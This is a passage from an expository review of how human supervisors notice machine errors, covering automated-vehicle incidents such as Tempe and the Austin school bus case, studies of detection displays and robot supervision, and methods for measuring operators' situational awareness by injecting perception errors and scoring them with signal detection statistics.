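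This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people deal with a machine's errors, as well as accept its good advice. It doesn't quite test time pressure, because the task's demands changed between the two experiments and the researchers did not compare deadlines.

A warning about the situations in which a machine often makes errors could help an operator who is short of time. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 80 of them occur in the 200 cases with glare, which the operator can recognise. The operator has time to check only 200 cases, and a full check always finds any error. Checking 200 cases at random would catch about 20 errors, whereas checking the 200 with glare would catch 80.

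However, the operator stops checking everything else and so misses all of the other 20 errors, about four of which random checks would have caught. The warning can also go out of date. If a software update fixed most of the glare errors but introduced errors elsewhere, so that only 10 of the 100 errors now occurred in glare, an operator who followed the old warning would catch fewer errors than one who checked at random.

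People do seem to shift their attention in this way. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of where an AI tended to fail at spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions improved overall accuracy with reviews and birds, but not significantly with satellite images, where people were already right about 90 percent of the time and the AI was much less accurate. People identifying birds corrected some failures that most people without the descriptions did not notice. The more consistent effect was that people relied more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not cover.

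In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that systems should tell users what they are good and bad at, because details of their inner workings are often unhelpful or confusing. The baggage screeners described earlier fit this argument, since detailed information did not improve their mental models. A useful warning has to name a situation the operator can recognise in time, which is difficult if the machine's errors have no visible pattern.

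### Feedback after the decision

Feedback comes after a decision, so it takes no time away from making that decision but cannot correct it. It may also determine whether explanations help at all. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments to see when people and an AI together did better than either alone. Explanations were associated with such a gain when participants also received feedback, and with a loss when they did not, probably because feedback lets people learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that feedback caused the difference.

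In the three vehicle-planning studies by Gegoff, Tatasciore and their colleagues that used time limits of 24 to 60 seconds, participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. They could see how the aid tended to fail over more than a hundred decisions, but they still did not reject more wrong advice when they had more detailed displays. Operators at work often get less feedback. A screener who clears a bag with a knife in it may never find out, and the supervisor of an automated car may never learn that it failed to detect a pedestrian who stayed on the kerb.

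## Noticing errors without an alarm while supervising vehicles and robots

Unlike a baggage screener, who must make a decision about every image, the supervisor of an automated car gets no prompt when a decision is due. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it drives on as smoothly as before, and the supervisor has to notice without help that a decision is needed. Researchers call an error that triggers no alarm a silent failure.

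The moving scene sets the deadline. A car at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in v/2a seconds. If T is the time until impact when nobody brakes, the operator can stop the car in time only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ T − v/2a

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would hit a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road (slowing by 7 metres per second every second) needs the distance the car would otherwise cover in 1.0 second, so braking must begin within 1.9 seconds. The invented times below show how an operator might use those 1.9 seconds.

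| Stage | What the operator does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (0.6 s) | Sees the pedestrian, and that the car is not slowing | Is looking elsewhere, or cannot see the pedestrian yet |
| Understanding (0.5 s) | Realises that the car has not detected the pedestrian | Assumes that the car is about to brake |
| Deciding (0.3 s) | Chooses to brake | Waits to see whether the car will correct itself |
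| Acting (0.4 s) | Moves a foot to the pedal | Brakes too gently, or steers the wrong way |

This operator stops the car about a metre short of the pedestrian. An operator who notices half a second later, but does everything else equally well, hits the pedestrian at about 32 kilometres an hour.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timings below come from accounts of those findings by Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter summary.

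| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman but does not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system changes her label several times and restarts its tracking of her each time |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to swerve around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 | The system has now identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and recognises an emergency |
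| 0.2 | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing down, and the operator grabs the wheel |

According to Fortune (2019), the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see the woman in time. The NTSB found that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Uber had switched to one operator per test car less than five months earlier, so nobody else was there to notice. *Blind Spot* explains that the developers had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, so the operator had to perform any emergency manoeuvres.

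The car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour. By the formula above, hard braking had to begin by about 1.3 seconds before impact to bring it to a full stop. The alert came more than a second after that point, too late for even an operator with instant reactions to stop the car. Only someone already watching the road could have stopped it, and they might have had as much as four seconds, depending on when the woman became visible to the human eye.

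Restarting the tracking threw away the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. A person watching would have seen one woman walking steadily across the road, whatever label the software gave her. People are therefore well placed to catch this kind of error if they are looking. We cannot tell from a single crash how often operators look away, or how often attentive ones would have braked in time.

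### Showing drivers what the car has missed

Drivers might catch more failures that trigger no alarm if they could see what the car had detected, since a pedestrian without a box around them would stand out. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a moving simulator with 48 drivers who had held a licence for at least two years and were familiar with driver assistance. The car steered and braked for itself, while the drivers had to watch the road and take over when necessary.

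On a simulated windscreen display, one group saw coloured, labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected. A second group saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

Each driver was due to meet six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard and gave no warning. Three of the hazards were in plain view and three started out hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Each time, the box was absent, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both, so the display accurately showed the car's mistake. Drivers had about 10 seconds from the first visible clue to the collision and could brake or steer at any point. Wang and colleagues varied the display, the lighting and the visibility of the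 hazard, but did not compare deadlines or test a display that misreported what the car had detected.

Drivers took over in 186 events and failed to in 32, a total of 218 rather than the 288 that six events per driver would give. On average they had only 1.1 seconds left when they took over, which is barely enough to stop at 50 kilometres an hour. The simulator paused at the first firm movement of the wheel or brake and counted any such movement in time as a success, so some of the 186 takeovers might have ended in a collision on a real road.

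After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth as high at night as by day, and drivers had 0.6 seconds less to spare. They had about a second more when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden. The displays on their own had no significant effect on whether drivers took over.

The drivers also rated their situational awareness after each event, and those with boxes rated it higher than those with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes removed most of that advantage, possibly because the display became too busy. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points on its own and 21 when combined with boxes (scores ranged from 0 to 91). This is troubling because drivers gave the trust ratings just after the car had planned to drive into something.

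Wang and colleagues also report statistics in which awareness was a quarter of a point lower at night on a 7-point scale, although they describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which it rose after dark. Drivers' muscles were more likely to tense in preparation at night, which may be a sign of caution, but the drivers took over less often.

### What the awareness ratings can explain

Although the displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers, Wang and colleagues conclude that they helped indirectly by improving awareness. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a display into two parts:

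total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is the effect of the display on awareness, b is the link between awareness and takeovers, and c′ is any effect of the display that remains after accounting for awareness. For the boxes, a was 0.84 and b was 0.51, which gives an indirect effect of 0.43. The figures below are on a statistical scale for the tendency to take over, so their relative sizes are what matter. The last column is the sum of the two published estimates.

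| Display, compared with none | Through awareness (a × b) | Remaining effect (c′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant. But the planned path's remaining effect cancels its apparent benefit through awareness, so the best estimate is that the path did not change how often drivers took over. Its indirect effect alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a safety benefit. For the time drivers had left when they took over, the indirect effect was significant only for the boxes.

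None of the direct effects was significant, which Wang and colleagues say is consistent with awareness accounting for the entire benefit. But 12 drivers per display are too few to establish that. The plausible range for the boxes' direct effect was −0.68 to 0.70, so it could be larger than the indirect effect, in either direction.

The evidence is weakest for b, the link from awareness to takeovers. The researchers controlled which display each driver saw, so they have good grounds for saying that the boxes changed the ratings, but they did not control awareness. Some drivers may have been more alert than others, and so felt more aware and took over more often. Drivers also rated their awareness after the event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who had just braked in time had more reason to feel aware than one who had just hit a pedestrian, so takeovers may have raised the ratings,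 even if awareness also led to takeovers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The researchers used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a situation was, how much attention they could give it and how well they understood it. People can't report what they failed to notice, so a driver who never saw a pedestrian may honestly claim to have understood everything. Brain recordings offer some support for the ratings, because higher scores went with a pattern of activity that researchers associate with visual attention. A stronger test would measure awareness through behaviour, as the Automated Lane Change Test does by introducing errors for people to catch.

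### Displays of the car's detections, and trust

Earlier research on such displays used the same questionnaire, and participants could only watch. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies, reported in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The researchers showed its results by colouring in the objects a car had recognised.

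In the first study, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated drive with error-free colouring. The average awareness score was 16.3 without colouring and 19.6 when colouring covered pedestrians, vehicles and signs in the view through the windscreen. The same colouring on a tablet in the middle of the car did not help significantly, probably because viewers had to match the tablet to the road.

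The second study used real footage from the German city of Ulm and a real segmentation model, whose colours flickered when its classifications were uncertain. The 41 viewers again rated their awareness higher with colouring, at 21.0 compared with 16.6 without it. Trust was almost the same, averaging 3.32 with colouring and 3.31 without. One viewer wrote that the colours had exposed how poor the recognition was, and that without the colours they had trusted the car too much.

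That comment describes what a display of detections is supposed to do, but it wasn't typical. On average, viewers rated the car's ability to recognise things higher when they could see its flickering results than when they couldn't. They may have been impressed by how much the model got right, or may have had low expectations. Neither study asked viewers to find an error, so a higher awareness score doesn't mean they would have caught one.

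A larger study did not find the same benefit. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, showed 216 Americans a video of a drive through Ulm. Each person saw one of eight versions, which differed in whether they showed the car's detections, its predictions of what other road users would do, and its planned path. Overall awareness did not differ significantly between versions.

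Showing predictions raised the average rating of mental demand from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale. It also lowered the rating of how well the car recognised pedestrians from 5.7 to 4.5 out of 7, even though the drive was the same. Viewers who saw the planned path trusted the car less (3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5), whereas drivers who saw one in Wang and colleagues' simulator trusted the car more, possibly because only the path in the video changed colour to show the car's uncertainty.

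People who saw no display rated the car about as highly as anyone else, and sometimes higher. Colley and colleagues interpret this as overtrust, because these viewers knew little about how such cars work and had no evidence of how well this one was doing. They also mention that people's trust may already have been about right. Their study can't show which explanation is right because it did not compare anyone's trust with the car's real error rate. Viewers also found the displays of predictions cluttered, and annoyance with a display could lower their ratings of the car.

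When drivers can intervene, showing them what the car detects may reduce needless interventions. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that drivers who could see what the vehicle detected around it switched off the automation less often, and did not take longer to respond when they had to take over. Whether fewer interventions are an improvement depends on how many of the avoided ones were needed.

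### When to step in

A supervisor who notices that a machine is in difficulty must still judge whether it will recover by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this with 27 staff and PhD students at two Australian research institutions. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience with robotics or AI, and five were experienced. They watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to.

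The researchers planned one failure in each tunnel, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. These were navigation failures rather than perception errors, and the operators had tens of seconds to react rather than two or three. The operators received no explanation or alarm, but they could see the robot's map, planned route and camera feeds.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced operators gave it time to free itself. The researchers then continued each simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. The robot covered more ground after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Yet novices were as confident as the experienced operators, rating themselves 7.0 and 6.8 out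 of 10, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. (Eight of the 27 gave no usable confidence ratings.)

Acting early helps when a car is heading for a pedestrian, but in the tunnels it often meant interrupting a robot before it reached the planned failure. Each run ended with the first intervention, so a person who stepped in too soon had no chance to notice the real problem. The experiment therefore can't show whether novices were worse at recognising failures or only quicker to suspect one. Its statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

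The third tunnel came closest to a silent failure. Late in the run, the robot reached a junction and turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. It never got stuck, so nothing on the screen looked wrong unless the operator was keeping track of where it had been. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake, and in this tunnel the robot did better without human help. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask when it needed help, but a robot can't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't detect.

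Removing an alarm can also make operators act more. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor videos from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles at once and call for help if one was stuck. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a short message gave its reason for stopping. After 10 seconds, the border around its video turned from green to amber. At the end of each 15-minute session, one vehicle stopped for much longer than 10 seconds, but its border did not change colour.

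Without the amber border, people called for help more often, both when a vehicle needed it and when it did not. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more stuck vehicles. The rise in both hits and false reports suggests a shift in criterion, not necessarily a gain in sensitivity.

Bogg and Birrell propose that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle is stationary, and that the amber border relieved this pressure by indicating that the system had registered the stop. The instructions support a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that amber meant "stopped, but probably only for a while" and that green meant the vehicle was moving. A green border around a vehicle that had plainly stopped was therefore a visible perception error, and doubting the system was a sensible response. Under either explanation, the missing alert was hardly a silent failure, because the timer beside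 it kept running. The altered event always came last in its session, so fatigue or practice may also have contributed.

The messages had more influence than the border. People helped 92 percent of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. This works well if the vehicle can detect when it is stuck. According to IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, the same team found that one person could manage five vehicles, and that some people with only three intervened too often.

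### When the car asks and the person is wrong

When an automated vehicle refers a decision to a person, the risk of error moves to that person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. There was no crash. These findings are preliminary (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

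The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. In this incident, the car correctly stopped and sent a query about the feature that mattered, but the human check then made its response dangerous.

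The preliminary account does not establish why the assistant was wrong. Another car had passed the bus just before the answer, which could have suggested that the way was clear, and several more drivers made the same mistake. The question also combined two judgements, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An assistant who recognised the bus but couldn't make out the signals might have answered "No" when the correct answer was "I can't tell". SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published that August, gives industry guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. Even with training, a yes-or-no question would still be difficult to answer when the assistant can't see clearly, and a stationary car could wait for a better answer.

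## Measuring situational awareness with injected perception errors

The Austin incident shows that one remote assistant misjudged one scene, but not how often remote assistants make such mistakes. Measuring that from real machine errors would take a long time because good machines make few of them. It is also often unclear afterwards when an error began or whether anyone could have seen it. An experimenter who plants errors in the machine's output knows both in advance.

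Injected errors can also measure situational awareness. A supervisor who knows that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb should notice when the car's display shows an empty pavement, while one who hasn't seen the pedestrian has nothing to compare with the display. Reporting the error is therefore evidence that the supervisor was aware of the pedestrian. Supervisors provide this evidence as part of their job, without answering any questions.

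### Asking people what they know

Most established measures of awareness rely on questions. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes these measures and their shortcomings. In one such measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a simulation freezes at an unpredictable moment and the displays go blank. The participant answers questions about the scene, and the researchers compare the answers with what was there. Critics object that the freezes interrupt the task and that the questions may test memory rather than awareness, although early tests of SAGAT found little sign of either problem.

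The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and records how quickly and accurately people answer questions about it. But a question such as "Is anyone standing at the kerb?" directs the participant's attention to the kerb. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the self-rating questionnaire that Wang and colleagues gave their drivers, is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but its ratings often agree poorly with SAGAT and SPAM scores.

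A single awareness score can also hide which objects a person missed, so Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, scored SAGAT answers object by object. Twenty drivers sat in a simulator while an automated car waited at junctions. When the simulation paused, all pedestrians and vehicles vanished and several marked regions appeared on the junction. Drivers named the regions that had just held a pedestrian or vehicle and gave their confidence in each answer.

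The researchers tested whether coloured boxes around road users made drivers more aware of them. Each driver met matching pairs of junctions, with the pause coming before the boxes were due to appear at one junction and a second after at the other. The effect of the boxes depended on the type of road user, its location and how busy the junction was. However, the analysis concentrated on regions that held an important road user, so a driver who named almost every region could have scored well without knowing much. Counting the empty regions that drivers named would separate knowledge from guessing, as counting false reports does for operators.

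SAGAT can also show which level of awareness a display improves. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. The study compared an augmented-reality headset with a phone that gave the same information. The headset improved people's perception of the robot, but not their understanding of what it was doing, their ability to anticipate it, or their awareness of the surrounding room at any level. Eye tracking suggested that people with the headset directed the attention it freed to the virtual graphics rather than the room.

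An injected-error test would need different types of error to make such distinctions, but it would show whether people notice errors in the display. These experiments leave that question open because the boxes and arrows were correct in both, and nobody had to report an error in them. A driver may know exactly where every pedestrian was and still not notice that the display has omitted one.

### Events that demand a response

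In 1996, Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson proposed measuring pilots' awareness through "testable responses". The researcher scripts a hazard into a simulated flight, such as another aircraft or a storm on the planned route, so that a pilot who is aware of it has to act. The researcher then records whether and when the pilot acts. A failure to act is harder to interpret, because the pilot may not have seen the storm, may not have realised it lay on the route, or may have decided to wait.

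Injecting perception errors applies the same principle to the machine's own report. The required response can be as simple as pressing a button, so participants are less likely to decide to wait.

Airports use planted events during real work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied this practice, called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that it was not real. Screeners don't know which bags will contain one, and over months they see enough of them to produce a useful record. Ordinary bags serve as controls, although one could conceivably contain a real weapon.

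Threat image projection adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a bag but doesn't introduce an error into the detector's output, so by itself it measures how well screeners search. It could test how well they monitor the detector if the airport also controlled the frames drawn around suspected threats. A fictional knife with no frame would be an injected miss, and one with a frame around a harmless object elsewhere in the bag would be an injected miscue. The airport would also need to show fictional knives with correct frames for comparison, since a screener who misses all three kinds has trouble spotting knives rather than monitoring the detector.

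### The Automated Lane Change Test

Driving researchers had often staged a single failure for each participant. In a 1999 experiment by de Waard and colleagues, an automated car failed to brake for a vehicle that merged closely in front, and half the participants did nothing. A single failure surprises participants as a real one would, but each person can score only zero or one. In *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, Spießl (2011) designed a test with enough errors to compare people and conditions.

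The Automated Lane Change Test adapts a standard test of driver distraction in which people change lanes according to road signs. In Spießl's version, the car steers itself at 60 kilometres an hour along a straight, empty, three-lane road. A pair of signs every 100 to 140 metres shows which lane to use. The signs appear only when the car is 60 metres away, so drivers can't prepare, and the car starts its manoeuvre at once.

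The car obeys 81 of the 90 signs. On the other nine it makes one of three errors, each of which occurs three times:

| What the signs show | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Stay in this lane | Changes lane |
| Change lane | Stays in its lane |
| Change to one side | Changes to the other side |

The order is random, except that the first and last few signs never carry an error and no more than two errors occur in a row. About one sign in five tells the car to stay in its lane, so a car that doesn't change lane isn't necessarily wrong, and drivers have to compare every sign with the car's behaviour.

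To report an error, the driver turns the steering wheel towards the correct lane. In the simpler version of the test, the wheel doesn't affect the car, and a turn of 90 degrees counts as a response. In the other version, the wheel moves as the car steers, and a driver who applies enough force takes control. The response window opens when the signs appear and closes when the next signs appear, 6.0 to 8.4 seconds later. The scores are the average response time and the numbers of missed errors and false interventions.

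The errors injected in this test are wrong actions rather than wrong reports, so the driver can't tell whether the car misread the sign or read it correctly and then chose the wrong lane. The car also doesn't explain its actions, and the test doesn't compare deadlines.

In the first study, 28 people did the simpler version seven times, once by itself and six times with another task. Each row below covers 252 errors (nine per person).

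| Other task | Average response time | Missed errors | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 s | 1 | 1 |
| Listening to an audio book | 1.79 s | 0 | 2 |
| Reading short texts | 1.85 s | 3 | 5 |
| Talking on the phone | 1.87 s | 17 | 19 |
| Reading long texts | 1.91 s | 1 | 2 |
| Entering a destination | 2.01 s | 16 | 9 |
| Searching a map | 2.06 s | 26 | 6 |

People with no other task caught all but one of the errors. They knew that errors would occur, and each one was obvious to anyone who looked at the signs. The test is therefore too easy for the number of errors caught to separate attentive drivers from one another, but their response times can still be compared.

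The phone call is the most informative condition because it left people free to watch the road. People on the phone responded almost as quickly as people reading short texts, but missed more than five times as many errors. They also intervened wrongly more often than in any other condition. A change in how readily people intervene can't explain both increases, because people who intervene more readily should miss fewer errors. The conversation probably made people worse at comparing the signs with what the car was doing.

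People who searched the map missed more errors than people on the phone but made fewer false interventions. Pooling everyone's responses gives a sensitivity (d') of roughly 4 for both tasks. The map may have made people more reluctant to act, but looking away from the road can produce the same pattern, because someone looking at the map can neither catch an error nor misjudge a correct manoeuvre. Spießl recorded where people looked during the visual tasks, which helps to separate errors they never looked at from errors they saw but didn't correct.

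The test also detected the effects of aids for the driver. People recognised errors better when the steering wheel moved with the car. In a later study, Spießl gave drivers a display of the path the car was about to take, and they recognised errors best when the path appeared to lie on the road. Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment found no such benefit from showing a planned path. The type of error may explain the difference. Spießl designed the path display mainly to reveal a car drifting slowly out of its lane, which a line on the road shows directly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the path looked sensible, and drivers had to notice that it ran through a pedestrian.

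### Generating realistic errors

Lane errors are easy to script, but a display of detected objects can go wrong in many more ways. If the errors are ones that no real machine would make, participants could learn to look for the wrong things. Engineers who test automated cars also need realistic errors, and some deliberately corrupt a simulated car's perception to see how it drives.

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) treats the machine's list of detected objects as the true list plus an error. The error can remove an object, add one, give it the wrong class, or change a property such as its position. In this model, errors can depend on the object's position relative to the car's sensors, on conditions such as fog or darkness, and on what happened a moment earlier.

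That last dependence matters because real detectors often lose an object for several frames in a row. Piazzoni and colleagues produced such misses with a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In each frame, an object that the machine is detecting has a probability p of becoming lost, and a lost object has a probability q of reappearing. In the long run,

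share of time detected = q/(p + q)

average length of a miss = 1/q frames

Two invented detectors, each running at ten frames a second, show how much the detection rate leaves out.

| | Flickering detector | Detector with long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.056 | 0.0056 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of time detected | 90% | 90% |
| Average miss | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Average time between misses | 1.8 s | 18 s |

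An operator would see a flickering box in one case and a pedestrian with no box for two seconds in the other. The difference also affects the car's driving. In Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations of cars following another vehicle, the length of the longest miss affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Raising the detection rate above about 75 percent made no further difference.

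They also imitated the tracking failure in the Tempe collision by making the software treat a pedestrian it had already detected as a new object. When this happened often enough, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed to brake. An experimenter could use this type of error to test operators, but the display would have to show more than a plain box around each object, because the box would stay on the pedestrian throughout. It could show each object's estimated direction, for example.

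In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) present a more recent framework with a wider choice of errors. They use "hallucination" for any false perception that reaches the software controlling the car, and they injected six types as a simulated car crossed a road where five other vehicles had priority. The table's last column is an inference about what a person would see if a display marked each detected vehicle with a box.

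| Injected hallucination | What the software changes | What an operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes a chosen vehicle | A vehicle with no box |
| Phantom | Adds a vehicle | A box on empty road |
| Linear drift | Shifts every position | Boxes beside the vehicles |
| Angular drift | Rotates the view by 5 to 25 degrees | Boxes that are further off for distant vehicles |
| Blind region | Hides a strip of the view | Boxes that vanish and return |
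| Latency | Delays the data | Boxes that trail behind moving vehicles |

The experimenter also sets how likely the error is, from 1 to 50 percent in these simulations, and whether it is intermittent or permanent. Small rotations and delays can produce large errors. A rotation of 5 degrees shifts the box of a vehicle that is 50 metres away by more than 4 metres, and a delay of half a second puts the box of a car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour 7.5 metres behind it.

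In more than 18,350 simulations, latency and drift were among the errors that significantly raised the risk of a collision. These results can help an experimenter choose errors that matter for safety, but they don't show which errors an operator would notice, because the simulations tested vehicles, not people. An operator may easily spot boxes that trail behind every car, for instance, but overlook a missing box on one car among five. The framework doesn't include misclassification, so the experimenter would have to add it.

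An experimenter must also decide where to insert the error. If only the display is changed, the car still drives correctly, and the operator can find the error only by comparing the display with the road. If only the data that control the car are changed, the display looks right, and the only clue is how the car drives. A real perception error would usually affect both. *Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a virtual-reality study with 60 participants, altered the scene, using stop signs of a kind that misleads automated vehicles, and separately measured whether people noticed the signs and how they responded.

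### Designing the test

Suppose a researcher tests people who supervise an automated car through a display of its detections. The test is a ten-minute simulated drive, divided into 120 five-second windows. The display is wrong in 20 windows and right in the other 100.

The researcher first chooses errors that match the levels of situational awareness. A missing bounding box tests whether the operator has seen the object. To catch an error about what the object means or will do next, the operator must do more than see it.

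| Level of awareness | Injected error | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A pedestrian has no box | That someone is there |
| Comprehension | The label "parked bus" appears on a school bus with flashing red lights | What the lights mean |
| Projection | The display predicts that a running child will stay on the pavement | Where the child is heading |

The last of these is strictly a prediction error and requires a display that shows predictions. The levels also don't separate perfectly. An operator who doesn't notice the wrong label on the bus may have misunderstood the lights or never looked at the bus, so the researcher should also remove the boxes from some similar buses for comparison.

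The researcher next sets how visible each error is and how long it lasts. A pilot group can look at paused scenes for as long as they like. If they can't find an error, failing to report it during the drive is little evidence of poor awareness, and the researcher should remove it or make it easier to see. The remaining errors should vary in difficulty, because a test in which everyone catches everything can't distinguish between people. Duration needs particular care in a test with a deadline, because a box that disappears for only half a second may be back before the operator looks.

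The error rate is a compromise, because a lower rate is more realistic but gives fewer errors to score. Spießl chose one error in ten partly because of an earlier experiment by Buld and colleagues, in which people supervising a machine that sorted coloured balls responded more slowly as errors became rarer, and most slowly when the machine was right 90 percent of the time. The invented drive has an error in one window out of six. That rate is high, but it gives 20 errors in ten minutes of driving, while one error in every hundred windows would take about 2.8 hours to give the same number.

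The researcher then randomises the order, with limits like Spießl's to prevent long runs of errors. Making two versions of the drive also helps. A scene that contains an error in one version has a correct display in the other, and each participant sees only one version. Comparing responses to the two versions shows whether people responded to the error or to something odd about the scene.

Some of the 100 correct windows should contain distant or half-hidden pedestrians with correct boxes. If every pedestrian who is hard to see lacks a box, participants can learn to report an error whenever the scene looks difficult.

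The researcher fixes the response window before collecting data. The window should open when a person could first see the evidence, which may be after the software makes the change. It should close before the next error begins and while a response would still be useful.

The length of the window also affects the score. An operator who makes five false reports in 100 correct windows has a false report rate of 5 percent. If the researcher divided the same drive into ten-second windows, only 40 would be free of errors, and the same five reports would give a rate of 12.5 percent. If the operator caught 14 of the 20 errors, d' would fall from 2.17 to 1.67 with no change in behaviour.

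### Scoring two operators

Two hypothetical operators take the test, and the formulas for d' and the criterion (c) give these results:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors reported (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| False reports (of 100) | 5 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 85% |
| False report rate | 5% | 30% |
| d' | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| c | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Share of reports that were right | 74% | 36% |

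B catches three more errors but is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and almost two thirds of B's reports are wrong. B might still be the better choice if missed errors are dangerous and false reports do little harm.

Twenty errors are too few to measure either person's hit rate precisely. A common way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for a small sample is to first add two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses. For A, whose observed hit rate is 70 percent, this gives an interval of about 48 to 86 percent, which just includes B's 85 percent.

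The difference in d', 0.61, is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.52, so two equally sensitive operators could easily produce a gap of that size by chance. If the rates stayed the same, the researcher would need almost three times as many windows, including about 58 errors, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The difference in criterion is already more than three times its standard error, so this test can show that B reports errors more readily, but not that B is less able to recognise them.

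A perfect score is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of opportunities, for both errors and correct outputs. Someone who reports all 20 errors then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or about 98 percent. Researchers should apply this adjustment to every participant, not just those with perfect scores.

### Errors that nobody reports

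Errors that an operator never reports have no response time. Spießl's average excludes them, as many studies do, which can make people who miss difficult errors look fast.

Suppose A reported 14 errors in an average of 1.8 seconds each. B reported the same 14 errors at the same speed, then caught three harder ones after 4 seconds each. B's average is 2.2 seconds, so B appears slower even though B was as fast as A on every error they both reported.

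The remedy is to keep all 20 errors in the analysis and treat the unreported ones as taking longer than the window. The median response time is then the same for both operators, because it depends only on the faster reports. Counting each unreported error as the full five seconds instead gives averages of 2.76 seconds for A and 2.61 for B. These correctly put B ahead, but they measure time spent within the window, not true response times.

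The same adjustment changes Spießl's results. For the errors they caught, people responded 0.35 seconds slower with the map than with no other task. If each missed error is counted as 7.2 seconds, the average length of the window, the gap grows to roughly 0.86 seconds.

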